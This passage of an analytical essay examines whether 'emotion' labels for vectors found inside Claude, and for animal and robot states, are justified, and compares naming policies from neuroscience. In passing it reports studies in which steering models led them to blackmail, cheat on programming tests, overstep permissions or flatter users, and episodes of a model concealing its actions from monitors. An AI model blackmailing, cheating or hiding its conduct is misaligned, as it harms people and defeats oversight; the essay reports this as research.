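Sofroniew and colleagues, unlike Breazeal, say how their system's emotions differ from human ones. The model has no body, so it has no racing heart or rush of hormones. A person experiences emotions from a single point of view, whereas the same vectors represent the emotions of the Assistant, the user and any character in a story. Human emotions also usually last. Someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters to the next few words.

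The researchers did look for a lasting state. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which a character had some emotion, even if the character hid it or talked about something else. The classifier did well on similar dialogues it hadn't seen, but on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content. The researchers took this as a failure, though they point out that the model could keep track of an emotion in other ways, for example by looking back at earlier text when needed.

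The study is less complete on implementation. The researchers explain how they obtained the vectors, but do not trace how a larger "desperate" component leads to a threatening email. Hollowell (2026) reports in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* that the researchers also released neither their code nor their stories. Outsiders can't run the experiments on Claude itself, because the method requires access to the network's internal activity.

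### Is "sleepy" an emotion?

In their introduction, Sofroniew and colleagues write that models probably represent human attributes besides emotion concepts, such as hunger, fatigue, physical discomfort and disorientation. Yet their list of emotion words includes "tired", "sleepy", "weary", "worn out" and "disoriented", as well as "hurt", which can refer to bodily pain or an insult. The list doesn't include hunger or curiosity, though Goldenberg and Gross mistakenly name curiosity as one of the concepts in the study.

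In 1987, the psychologists Ortony, Clore and Foss proposed that the best examples of emotion words refer to mental conditions rather than bodily or external ones, clearly describe states, and are mainly about affect rather than thought or behaviour. These criteria divide a sample of the 171 words roughly as follows.

| Main reference | Words from the list |
|---|---|
| A mental state centred on affect | Afraid, angry, ashamed, happy, proud, sad |
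| A mental state centred on thought | Mystified, perplexed, puzzled, skeptical |
| A way of behaving, often a lasting trait | Docile, kind, lazy, obstinate, patient, stubborn |
| A bodily condition | Sleepy, sluggish, tired, worn out |
| Outside circumstances | Safe, stuck, trapped |

Only the first row contains clear emotion words. The others are debatable in different ways. A person can be safe or trapped without knowing it, which is much less likely with being ashamed. Some words could also belong in a different row. "Trapped" often describes how someone feels about a job, and a writer told to portray a trapped character may well produce a desperate one. The list also includes "indifferent", which normally describes someone who has no emotion about the matter.

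The loose list does not affect the finding about blackmail, which depends on what happens when researchers add the "desperate" vector. It matters more for claims about all 171 words together. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors differed most along a dimension that corresponded closely to valence, with a correlation of 0.81 among the 45 words that also appeared in an older study of human ratings. The second-largest difference corresponded to arousal, with a correlation of 0.66. Psychologists have long used valence and arousal to organise human emotions.

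Hollowell repeated this part of the study on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that anyone can download, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude. The valence result replicated well, with a correlation of 0.72. Arousal reached 0.67, but only with the complete word list and in the later stages of the network, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. With random selections of 27 words, the second dimension's median correlation with arousal fell to 0.43. The arousal result therefore depends on the list, but Hollowell varied only the number of words, not their kind, so "sleepy" and similar words may help produce the arousal dimension.

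Hollowell used a version of Gemma that had been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Much of the structure was already present in the fixed numbers Gemma uses to represent individual words before it takes account of context. The arrangement of the vectors therefore reflects how language describes emotions, and provides little evidence that an assistant has them. Sofroniew and colleagues would probably agree, since they call the arrangement unsurprising and treat it as a check on their method. Hollowell did not repeat the steering experiments.

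The word list also raises the question of controls. Sofroniew and colleagues say that the same method would extract many other concepts, and they claim no special status for emotions. To show that *emotion* concepts have these effects, one would want to know how often the model blackmails when researchers steer with vectors for hunger, haste or having little time.

### Emotion, concept or situation?

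Peiris argues that the vectors may represent situations. People often use emotional language to describe having few options and little time, so a model that represents this predicament will have activity that correlates with "desperate". Steering with the vector would then work by making the model act as if it were in that predicament. "Desperation" would be a rough human name for the predicament.

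Some of the evidence for this comes from a set of experiments in the Mythos Preview system card. Adding vectors for unpleasant emotions made the model stop and think, and reduced destructive actions such as overstepping its permissions. But adding a vector for "perfectionist", a personality trait rather than an emotion, had the same effects. Peiris thinks it is more natural to suppose that both kinds of vector shift the model towards situations that call for care.

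Another of Peiris's arguments is weaker. Adding the "desperate" vector to Sonnet 4.5 increased cheating, but in an example that Sofroniew and colleagues give, the text shows no sign of desperation. Peiris takes this as evidence against desperation as the cause, but people can also be composed while doing desperate things. More generally, situations and emotions are not so clearly separate. According to appraisal theories, desperation arises partly from judging that a goal matters and that few options remain. A vector that represents this judgement could therefore be part of an emotion, and the question would then be what else the emotion requires.

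Peiris proposes measuring emotion vectors during episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it was doing. Anthropic analysed some such episodes with other tools, but reported no results for emotion vectors. If the vectors showed little activity during the concealment, monitoring them would miss some of the behaviour that developers most want to catch.

Goldenberg and Gross would say that Claude lacks a reorganisation of the whole system. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action, and it lasts long enough to shape an episode of behaviour. They hold that nothing comparable happens in Claude, because each pass through the network follows the same fixed sequence of computations. But a fixed sequence can produce different results. The weight the network gives to each earlier word depends on the text, and steering might change that weight too. Goldenberg and Gross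 cite no experiment that tested whether it does.

They also object that the vectors are too consistent. Brain studies have not found one reliable pattern of activity for each emotion, so a fixed "fear" vector looks to them more like the meaning of a word than an emotion. But averaging activity over 1,200 stories yields one vector no matter how much the activity varies between stories, so the vector is poor evidence of consistency. The objection is also hard to reconcile with their own view that an AI system's emotions need not physically resemble ours.

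Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, more cautiously asks whether the states found in language models work as pleasant and unpleasant states do, leaving consciousness aside. He accepts that the models' states vary in degree, can be positive or negative, and arise without anyone asking the model about them. But in humans, pleasant states also make us seek more of something and unpleasant ones less, and both affect attention, memory and judgement. Researchers have mostly not tested for these effects in language models. Sofroniew and colleagues steered a model with individual emotions, but never along the dimension of valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant. Steering with "happy" and with "sad" both reduced blackmail, so valence alone doesn't explain that behaviour.

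Williams's most telling point is that my pain is mine in a way that my belief about your pain is not, and the vectors do not mark this difference. The same vectors are active when the model represents the Assistant's sadness, a user's sadness, or the sadness of a character the Assistant has agreed to play. This is what we would expect if they represent beliefs about emotions, but it does not prove that they do, because another part of the network might treat the Assistant's case differently.

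*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more mechanical explanation, proposed by Sun and colleagues. They steered three smaller models along valence and arousal, which changed how often the models refused requests. They suggest that the words models use to refuse already lie in the unpleasant, low-arousal region, so steering simply makes those words more or less likely. This could explain some of the changes in Claude's tone, but it is harder to see how it would explain a plan to cheat on a programming test when the text contains no emotional words.

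### From "no subjective experience" to "healthier psychology"

Sofroniew and colleagues say they do not claim that the model experiences emotions, but they end with advice on training models for "healthier psychology". Scheutz would suspect that somewhere in the argument the emotion words had regained their human sense. We can check by renaming the "desperate" vector V1 and the "calm" vector V2, and seeing whether the advice still follows.

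| Advice | Advice without emotion words | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for strong desperation while the model is in use | Watch for high V1, which increased blackmail and cheating | The steering results, and V1 being a reliable warning outside the tests |
| Consider making models calmer under pressure | Consider raising V2, which reduced blackmail and cheating | The steering results, but V2 also increased undue agreement with users |
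| Avoid teaching models to suppress emotional expression | Avoid training away the text that goes with V1 | The assumption that V1 would stay active and the model would learn to conceal things more generally |
| Include examples of healthy emotional regulation in the training text | Include text about people who cope well under pressure | The assumption that what is healthy in people leads to good behaviour in models |

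None of this advice requires the model to feel anything, so it does not contradict the disclaimer about experience. The first two items still hold fairly well when the names are changed. The other two depend on a similarity of function that the experiments only partly support. The cheating without visible desperation shows that a vector can affect behaviour without a matching effect on tone. It does not show that training against emotional language would teach a model to be secretive, which Sofroniew and colleagues present as a risk, saying they are very uncertain about best practice.

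"Healthier" is the word most likely to mislead. A person with a healthier psychology is better off, but the benefit in this advice is that the model cheats less, threatens nobody and disagrees politely, which may or may not leave the model itself better off. The researchers put "psychology" in quotation marks in the sentence that introduces the advice, but not in the heading above it, and a similar heading in Anthropic's public summary also lacks them. Anthropic also explains in the summary that when Claude writes a story, the vectors track the character's emotions and may afterwards go back to "representing Claude's". The summary has dropped the word "functional" by that point, though a reader who started at the top would have seen the disclaimer.

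Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder and one of the study's authors, went a little further at the presentation of Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical. Williams quotes him as saying that his team finds "internal states that functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He added that he did not know what this meant. He kept the qualifier "functionally", but his audience would naturally suppose that the states belong to the model as joy and grief belong to a person. The finding that the model uses the same vectors for every character gives some reason to doubt that.

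Anthropic defends the vocabulary by arguing that researchers who say a model is acting "desperate" are pointing to a measurable pattern with demonstrable effects, and that without such words they might miss important behaviour. But a label such as "V1" would point to the same pattern just as precisely, so the human word is justified only if it leads people to form accurate expectations of the model's behaviour.

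Emotion words help predict some of these results but not others. Anyone who thought of V1 as desperation and V2 as calm would have guessed their effects on blackmail. They might also have guessed that a little anger would increase blackmail, while extreme anger would spoil the plan. Both happened. With a lot of anger added, the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. But few people would have predicted that desperation could leave no trace in the text. On this evidence, emotion words are a good source of hypotheses for experimenters, who can test them, but a reader who sees such a word in a summary can't check what they infer from it.

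### Pleasure, welfare and distress in other studies

Other research groups use the word "functional" for quite different things. Williams describes a 2026 study by Ren and colleagues, who claim to measure "functional pleasure and pain". They showed 56 models conversation transcripts, formatted as though the model had taken part, and asked each model which conversation had made it "more happy / less sad". From the answers, they calculated a score for each conversation. A model's choices were fairly consistent, and some models were clearly more likely to end low-scoring conversations when they had the option.

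This study comes closer to the fault that Scheutz described. Ren and colleagues take no position on conscious experience, yet they say their measure captures "felt" quality rather than abstract preference. If the disclaimer holds, the score can't measure how anything felt. The question also presupposes that the model was happy or sad, and Williams suggests that this wording may prompt the model to play the part of someone who was.

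Han and colleagues, also in 2026, trained a small model to navigate a maze of symbols that brought rewards or penalties. They subtracted its average activity on some routes from its activity on others to obtain a direction they call a "functional welfare axis". They describe it as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals. Pushing the model toward the bad end of the axis made it express doubt about its answers and refuse more requests. But as Williams remarks, a cool-headed chess player can keep track of a losing position without much displeasure. "Progress estimate" would describe the axis at least as well as "welfare", without suggesting that anything is good or bad for the model.

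The three studies use similar names for a direction taken from emotional stories, a score calculated from answers, and a direction taken from success and failure in a maze. Han and colleagues compared their axis with the valence dimension of emotion vectors extracted by Anthropic's method, and later writers describe the match very differently. Hollowell calls the alignment tight and cites an R² of 0.948, a statistic with a maximum of 1. Williams cites a cosine similarity of 0.12, which puts the two directions about 83 degrees apart, nearly at right angles. Both figures could be correct, since emotions can fall in the same order along two directions that otherwise have little in common. But "functional welfare" and "functional emotion" refer to different things.

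Soligo and colleagues, whom Sofroniew and colleagues cite, use "distress" more plainly, to mean distressed-sounding text from Google's Gemma and Gemini models. The word is easy to defend as a description of output. Soligo and colleagues propose further training to reduce such text, but this is close to what Sofroniew and colleagues warn about, since they think penalising displays of negative emotion could teach a model to hide the state behind them. Whether such training removes distress depends on whether the word means the text or something inside the model.

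### How other writers put the finding

Press coverage largely kept the disclaimer about experience. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Identifies ‘Emotional Vectors’ Inside Claude That Can Influence AI Behavior* states that the researchers stop short of claiming that models experience emotions. However, its headline changes "emotion vectors" to "emotional" ones, and the article says that the study examines how Claude simulates "171 different human-like emotions". The number 171 is just the number of words the researchers chose for their list, which includes "sleepy" and "stubborn".

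In *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, Nicole Rust notes that we speak of a laptop's memory without supposing that the laptop experiences remembering, and suggests that "emotion" could have a functional sense too. She thinks another word would prevent confusion but that good alternatives are hard to find. She mostly writes of "emotion equivalents", but "Claude's emotions" also appears several times.

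Sofroniew and colleagues did not investigate whether Claude experiences feelings. Rust nevertheless writes in the essay that it does not. Because there is no evidence that Claude has feelings, Rust infers that something like emotion can exist without them.

She also describes a coding session in which the "desperate" vector became active as the model noted how much of its computing budget it had used. According to Rust, this prompted the model to work efficiently, much as anxiety about an exam makes people study. But the researchers only observed the vector in that session and did not steer it. They showed in other tests that the vector can affect behaviour, but Rust seems to have inferred its effect in this session from the human meaning of "desperate".

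Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a summary by a Stanford neuroscience laboratory, is mostly careful in its wording. It refers to "emotion concepts" and explains that adding the pattern for desperation made the model cheat. But it concludes that a kind of "psychiatric monitoring and intervention" can be useful for language models. Psychiatrists treat patients, and nothing in the experiments shows that the model is one. Monitoring and adjusting its activity would work just as well without the psychiatric label.

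## Which ways of naming have been proposed, and what does each cost?

Researchers who don't want readers to confuse a technical term such as "emotion" with its human sense can reserve the word for conscious states, define it by what a state does, replace it with a neutral label, or keep it but demand better evidence before applying it. Neuroscientists who study fear in animals have argued about these choices since about 2012, and their dispute gives some idea of what changing the vocabulary can achieve.

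### Reserving "fear" for the feeling

In a standard experiment, a rat hears a tone just before it gets a shock to its feet. After this training, the tone alone makes the rat freeze. Researchers have long called this procedure fear conditioning. Joseph LeDoux spent much of his career using it to trace how the brain turns the tone into a defensive response. The amygdala, a region deep in the brain, is central to that process.

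As LeDoux recounts in *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (2022), people in this field meant two things by "fear". Those with a behaviourist background meant a physiological state that connects a threat to a defensive response, and they seldom explained this. Others meant the conscious feeling, which they thought deep brain regions produced in rats and humans alike. Outsiders assumed everyone meant the feeling. *Putting the “mental” back in “mental disorders”* adds that the behaviourist group often slipped into the everyday sense when they discussed what their animal studies implied for patients. Scheutz complained about the same switch in meaning in AI.

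LeDoux held that the amygdala works without consciousness and that conscious fear comes from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He tried to keep the two apart in his writing, but people still introduced him at lectures as the person who discovered how the amygdala makes us feel afraid. This is his own account of his audience, and he admits that he was not always clear enough, but it suggests that a disclaimer can fail for decades if the word for the human feeling stays in use.

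LeDoux (2014) called his earlier usage a mistake. He now calls the procedure "threat conditioning" and the brain mechanism a "defensive survival circuit", and keeps "fear" for the conscious feeling. As Paul and Mendl point out in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* (2025), his survival circuits also include those for feeding and reproduction. If roboticists adopted the same scheme, a hunger mechanism and a fear mechanism would both be survival circuits, and nobody would need to decide whether either was an emotion or a motivation.

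The proposal is partly a theory about the brain. LeDoux thinks information about a threat travels by separate routes to the amygdala, which controls the body's response, and to the cortex, which helps produce the feeling. If a single system produced both the response and the feeling, separate names would suggest a division that doesn't exist.

The policy also creates problems for communication. The Transmitter's *Emotion research has a communication conundrum* (2025) notes that researchers readily say a monkey has "memory" when it looks longer at a new picture than at a familiar one, without asking for evidence of conscious recollection. Requiring evidence of conscious experience for emotion sets a higher standard. It also leads some researchers to replace "mood" in animals with phrases such as "temporally extended affective state", which few people outside the field would want to read about.

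LeDoux reserves "fear" for conscious states. According to *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, a review of one of his later books, he also holds that nobody can feel fear without having a word for it, so animals and infants can feel aroused but not afraid. Someone could adopt his use of "fear" and still reject this claim.

### Defining emotion by what it does

The biologist David Anderson and the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs went the other way. They kept the word "emotion" for animals, but defined it through four features, or "emotion primitives", that researchers can look for without settling whether the animal feels anything:

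- **Valence:** the state is positive or negative, and typically goes with approach or withdrawal.
- **Scalability:** it varies in strength, as when anxiety grows into panic.
- **Persistence:** it outlasts whatever set it off.
- **Generalisation:** many different things can cause it, and it can lead to different responses.

In *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, Adolphs (2026) adds priority over other behaviour to the features of emotion. A charging tiger, a bear and a man with a gun can all cause fear, and a frightened person may hide, run or fight. The knee-jerk reflex, by contrast, has one cause, a tap below the knee, and one effect. Adolphs says one would also build these features of emotion into an artificial system if its emotions were to control behaviour more flexibly than reflexes and faster than deliberate planning.

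He excludes hunger and thirst because they are not about something in the environment, and he would rather call the brain's reward system motivational than emotional. This puts him closer to Cañamero than to Breazeal. But he concedes that the line between emotions and simpler states may be a matter of convention. For example, the courtship displays of some birds have priority, valence and persistence, but they are mostly all-or-none and occur only in response to particular stimuli. Researchers could agree on these features and still disagree about whether the bird is in an emotional state.

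Researchers can at least test for the features. *Examining affective structure in chickens* reports an attempt to measure valence, intensity, persistence and generalisation through the birds' preferences for places. Adolphs also describes a study in which a program sorted the facial movements of mice and found evidence of intensity, persistence and generalisation. However, the study counted pain and the taste of something bitter as emotions, and he doubts that they are. Finding several of the features in a state therefore doesn't settle whether it is an emotion, even for Adolphs, who helped to propose them. *Animal emotion* makes the broader point that different working definitions give different answers about which animals have emotions.

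Adolphs distinguishes an emotional state from both the experience and the concept of it. His example is S.M., a patient whose amygdala was destroyed on both sides of the brain. She handled snakes and spiders without showing fear and seemed not to feel it, but she could describe what frightens people and how frightened people behave. Adolphs says a large language model would have the same concept of fear that she had. The dispute over Claude's emotion vectors depends on the same distinction.

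A functional definition does not solve LeDoux's original problem, because someone who reads "fear" in an abstract may never see the definition. His example is research on a circuit that makes flies freeze, which the researchers compared to "fear" circuits in mammals. In his view, such wording encourages journalists to conclude that flies feel fear as we do.

### Did the new words spread, and did the facts become clearer?

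LeDoux reports that his proposal has made some progress and met some resistance. *The Basolateral Amygdala*, a review, uses "threat conditioning" and "threat extinction" for the procedures. It also uses "fear- and anxiety-related disorders", which is consistent with his proposal because patients feel afraid. *Unconditional stimulus deflation is stimulus specific*, an animal study, keeps "fear conditioning". *Computational Modelling Reveals Slower Safety Learning and Threat Extinction* uses "fear conditioning" for the whole procedure and "threat learning" for one part of it.

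Three papers can't show how common each usage is. It is also hard to credit LeDoux with every use of "threat", since he says the word was already common in the field, though used inconsistently. Another review, *Understanding Emotions*, states that researchers now commonly reserve "fear" for the conscious feeling. That claim is wrong, or at least premature. *Viewpoints*, an exchange led by Mobbs (2019) for *Nature Neuroscience*, began from the observation that experts disagree about how to define fear. *On the Nature of Fear*, Scientific American's summary of the exchange, describes Adolphs as stressing how universal defensive behaviour is and Michael Fanselow as placing fear and anxiety on a scale of how close the threat is.

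Fanselow is LeDoux's most persistent critic. In *Emotion, motivation and function*, Fanselow (2018) treats fear as the whole system that evolved to defend against predators, including behaviour, bodily changes and experience. He and Zachary Pennington titled another paper *A return to the psychiatric dark ages with a two-system framework for fear* (2018).

Several disagreements about facts remained after the change of words, including one about treatment. *The Danger of LeDoux and Pine’s Two-System Framework for Fear*, a letter to a psychiatry journal, argues that behavioural and physiological measures have helped to predict which treatments work, and that a return to patients' own reports would waste what we have learned from animal studies. LeDoux thinks researchers' neglect of what patients feel is precisely why treatments are not more effective. But in 2014 he wrote that animal research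 has important implications for how the human brain comes to feel fear, though less direct ones than people had assumed.

LeDoux and Adolphs also disagree about how closely the feeling of fear depends on the amygdala. LeDoux cites experiments in which people showed amygdala activity and bodily responses to threats they had not consciously seen, but reported no fear. He adds that some patients with amygdala damage can still have emotional experiences. Adolphs's patient seems to have lost the feeling of fear along with the behaviour, which is harder to explain if the two arise by separate routes. These findings don't necessarily contradict one another, because a patient might lose fear and keep other emotions, or lose it only in some situations. Replacing "fear circuit" with "defensive survival circuit" can't decide between the theories, but it makes clearer that evidence is needed to show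 whether the circuit produces the feeling of fear, which the old name seems to imply.

In other cases the disagreement is only about the label. The Transmitter discusses a puff of air to the eye, which people find unpleasant and whose effects outlast the puff. Some researchers call the result an emotion, while others call it an affective state because they think an emotion also requires the person to interpret the situation. Both groups can accept the same facts about the eye and the brain. Similarly, *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear* reports that most researchers accept that animals have emotions and disagree mainly about feelings. They can agree about emotions because "emotion" there means a bodily reaction that prepares the animal to act.

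The dispute thus offers modest support for stating definitions, and not much for expecting a new vocabulary to produce agreement.

### Neutral and newly coined labels

Some researchers mark the borrowed word without replacing it. Paul and Mendl list the suffix in "fear-like", quotation marks around "wanting", and the capitals the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp used when he wrote of FEAR and RAGE in mammals. Readers could easily misunderstand these devices, because the quotation marks indicate states that an animal may not feel, while Panksepp used capitals for states he believed many animals did feel.

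*Utilizing the Walla Emotion Model to Standardize Terminological Clarity* (2026), an essay in *Brain Sciences*, proposes a more thorough scheme with three terms. *Affective processing* is the brain's rapid, unconscious evaluation of something as good or bad. A *feeling* is the conscious experience that follows if this processing is strong enough. An *emotion* is only the outward behaviour, such as a facial expression, a tone of voice or a gesture.

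The essay recommends that developers of face-reading software stop labelling pictures "happiness" and use "Positive Communicative Signal" instead. This is sensible because a smile may be polite or false, and software trained on the label "happiness" learns to treat every smile as a sign of happiness. The new label still implies that a smile communicates something positive, though the essay notes that in some cultures a smile can be a defence.

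The essay's use of "emotion" is much less neutral. It argues for keeping the word, since psychologists and therapists won't give it up, but redefines it so that a fake smile is an emotion and perfectly hidden terror is not. Language models also produce "emotions" in this sense because their text expresses them, although the essay holds that the models have neither feelings nor affective processing. Calling this output emotion conflicts with the essay's own definition, under which emotions serve to communicate a *felt* state. Readers who didn't know the new vocabulary would draw the wrong conclusion from a statement that a chatbot has emotions, and the essay offers no evidence that readers find this vocabulary clearer.

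Inventing a word avoids that problem, but readers then have to learn what it means. Sometimes they do, as with "implicit bias" and "motivated reasoning", which began as psychologists' terms and are now part of ordinary speech.

### Keeping the word and raising the standard

Shevlin and Halina give these examples in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care* (2019), where they suggest that AI may need new terms. Their main advice is about existing ones. They don't object to "memory" or "learning" in machines, but they ask for more care with "rich psychological concepts" such as agency, awareness and motivation. They want AI researchers to know the standards of evidence people apply when attributing these to animals.

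Their model is the study of *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute goals, knowledge and beliefs to others. In 1978 two psychologists asked whether chimpanzees have it. Researchers soon realised that an animal could pass many of the tests by following a rule about behaviour, such as that others look for food where they saw someone put it. They then designed experiments to separate the two explanations, including one that tests whether a chimpanzee can use its own experience to work out what a competitor can see. Forty years later, a consensus was emerging that chimpanzees understand some mental states, though not everyone accepted it.

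In 2018 a neural network called ToMnet learned to predict how simulated agents would move around a grid, and passed a standard test of whether it could allow for another agent's false belief. Shevlin and Halina report that psychologists would describe the network as reading behaviour, because it need not represent anyone's beliefs. They still regard the result as important because it showed that a system can pass the traditional tests by reading behaviour. Psychologists had suspected this but could not show it in animals whose learning history they didn't fully know.

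Researchers also have a moral reason to be careful with these terms. When they write of "intrinsically motivated agents", readers may think the programs literally have desires, and perhaps some responsibility for their actions, even if the programs only receive a bonus for novelty.

The policy is demanding, and it is harder to follow for emotion than for theory of mind, because comparative psychologists have no agreed test of emotion that AI researchers could use. Paul and Mendl offer one candidate. They define positive and negative affective states as states caused by rewards, punishers, the absence of either, or predictions of any of these. A reward is anything an animal will work for, and a punisher is anything it will work to avoid. This test suits chickens and rats, but it can be far too easy for a machine to pass. Almost any reinforcement-learning program will "work" to avoid a penalty,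 because its designer programmed it to maximise a total that the penalty reduces.

Researchers still need tests even when they can read the code. Shevlin and Halina point out that trained networks are hard to interpret, and that psychologists dispute what processes underlie these abilities even in adult humans. So knowing exactly how a program works doesn't tell us whether people do the same thing.

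### One robot variable under four policies

Suppose a delivery robot has a variable called B. B rises by 1 each second that the robot gets no closer to its goal, and halves every 10 seconds once the robot is moving again. The robot looks for another route when B is above 20 and beeps for help when B is above 40.

Suppose closed doors hold the robot up for 40 seconds. Then someone lets it through, and after 10 seconds of progress B has fallen to 20. If the robot meets another closed door, it looks for a different route after 1 second, whereas a robot with B at zero would wait 21 seconds. A person who had struggled with the earlier doors might also give up on the next one sooner than usual, so "frustration" is a tempting name.

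Someone who follows LeDoux would refuse the name "frustration" without evidence of conscious experience, and might write "obstruction response" instead. Someone who follows Adolphs and Anderson would check whether B has the features of an emotion. B varies in strength, persists after the obstacle has gone, responds to both doors and crowds, and interrupts the planned route. Its valence is doubtful, because nothing makes the robot avoid corridors where B rose before. Calling B "frustration" without mentioning this would lead readers to expect the robot to learn to avoid those corridors.

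A neutral name for B might be "blocked-goal counter". In the Walla model, B would not be a feeling, an emotion or affective processing, which belongs to a biological brain. The beep could count as an emotion, at least in the loose sense that a language model's text does.

Shevlin and Halina's standard requires us to consider a rival explanation, which is that the robot might simply change its route whenever it has been stuck for 21 seconds. Both explanations predict the same behaviour at the first door, but a frustrated robot would give up sooner at the next one. Even if the robot does give up sooner, it may only be keeping a tally of recent delays. The case for "frustration" would be stronger if the delays also affected something unrelated, such as how long the robot waits for a slow customer. We can predict the result for code this short by reading it, but we could learn something new by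 running the experiment on a trained network.

| Policy | Possible name for B | What a reader can infer | What the name hides | Findings that become harder to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve the word | Obstruction response | An obstacle sets it off and it changes behaviour | Any likeness to frustration, such as the early surrender at the next door | Studies of frustration in people and animals |
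| Define by function | Functional frustration | It has most features of an emotion | The missing valence, unless the paper mentions it | Studies of how frustration feels |
| Use a neutral label | Blocked-goal counter | What makes the number rise | What the number does to the robot | Nearly all psychology, since nobody looking for work on frustration would find the paper |
| Require evidence | Frustration, once it passes the tests | It behaves like frustration in the ways tested | Differences that nobody tested | All of them until it passes, and afterwards those about untested effects |

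Losing psychological findings can matter to an engineer. Moffat and colleagues describe a hungry animal that grows more determined before it despairs. A designer who remembered this might try making the robot push harder before it gives up, an idea less likely to occur to someone who thought of B as a counter. Anthropic defends emotion words for Claude on similar grounds.

### What a paper should report

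A researcher can use more than one naming policy in the same paper. The title can use a functional name and the methods section neutral terms, provided that the paper reports enough for readers to check the step from one to the other. The items below overlap with Scheutz's five questions, and the neutral description is what remains after McDermott's renaming test. Most items take a sentence or two, but ruling out a rival explanation can take a further experiment.

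| What to report | For the delivery robot | Policy it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper claims, denies or leaves open that the system feels anything | "We leave open whether the robot feels anything" | Reserve the word |
| One definition of each emotion or motivation term, and its use throughout, including in the title and abstract | "Frustration" means a negative, lasting response to a blocked goal | Define by function |
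| Which features in the definition the state has, and which it lacks | B persists, but has no clear valence | Define by function |
| How the paper separates emotions from motivations, if it does | B responds to obstacles outside the robot, whereas its charging drive responds to its battery | Define by function |
| What raises and lowers the state and what it changes, with all values, in words free of psychology | The rates, and the thresholds of 20 and 40 | Use a neutral label |
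| Whether each result is about an internal state or an outward signal | B is internal and the beep is a signal | Use a neutral label |
| The simplest rival explanation, and a test that separates it from the one proposed | A fixed 21-second limit, tested at a second closed door | Require evidence |
| Each finding about people or animals that the argument relies on, and the evidence that it carries over | Early surrender after a delay, if studies of people show it too | Require evidence |
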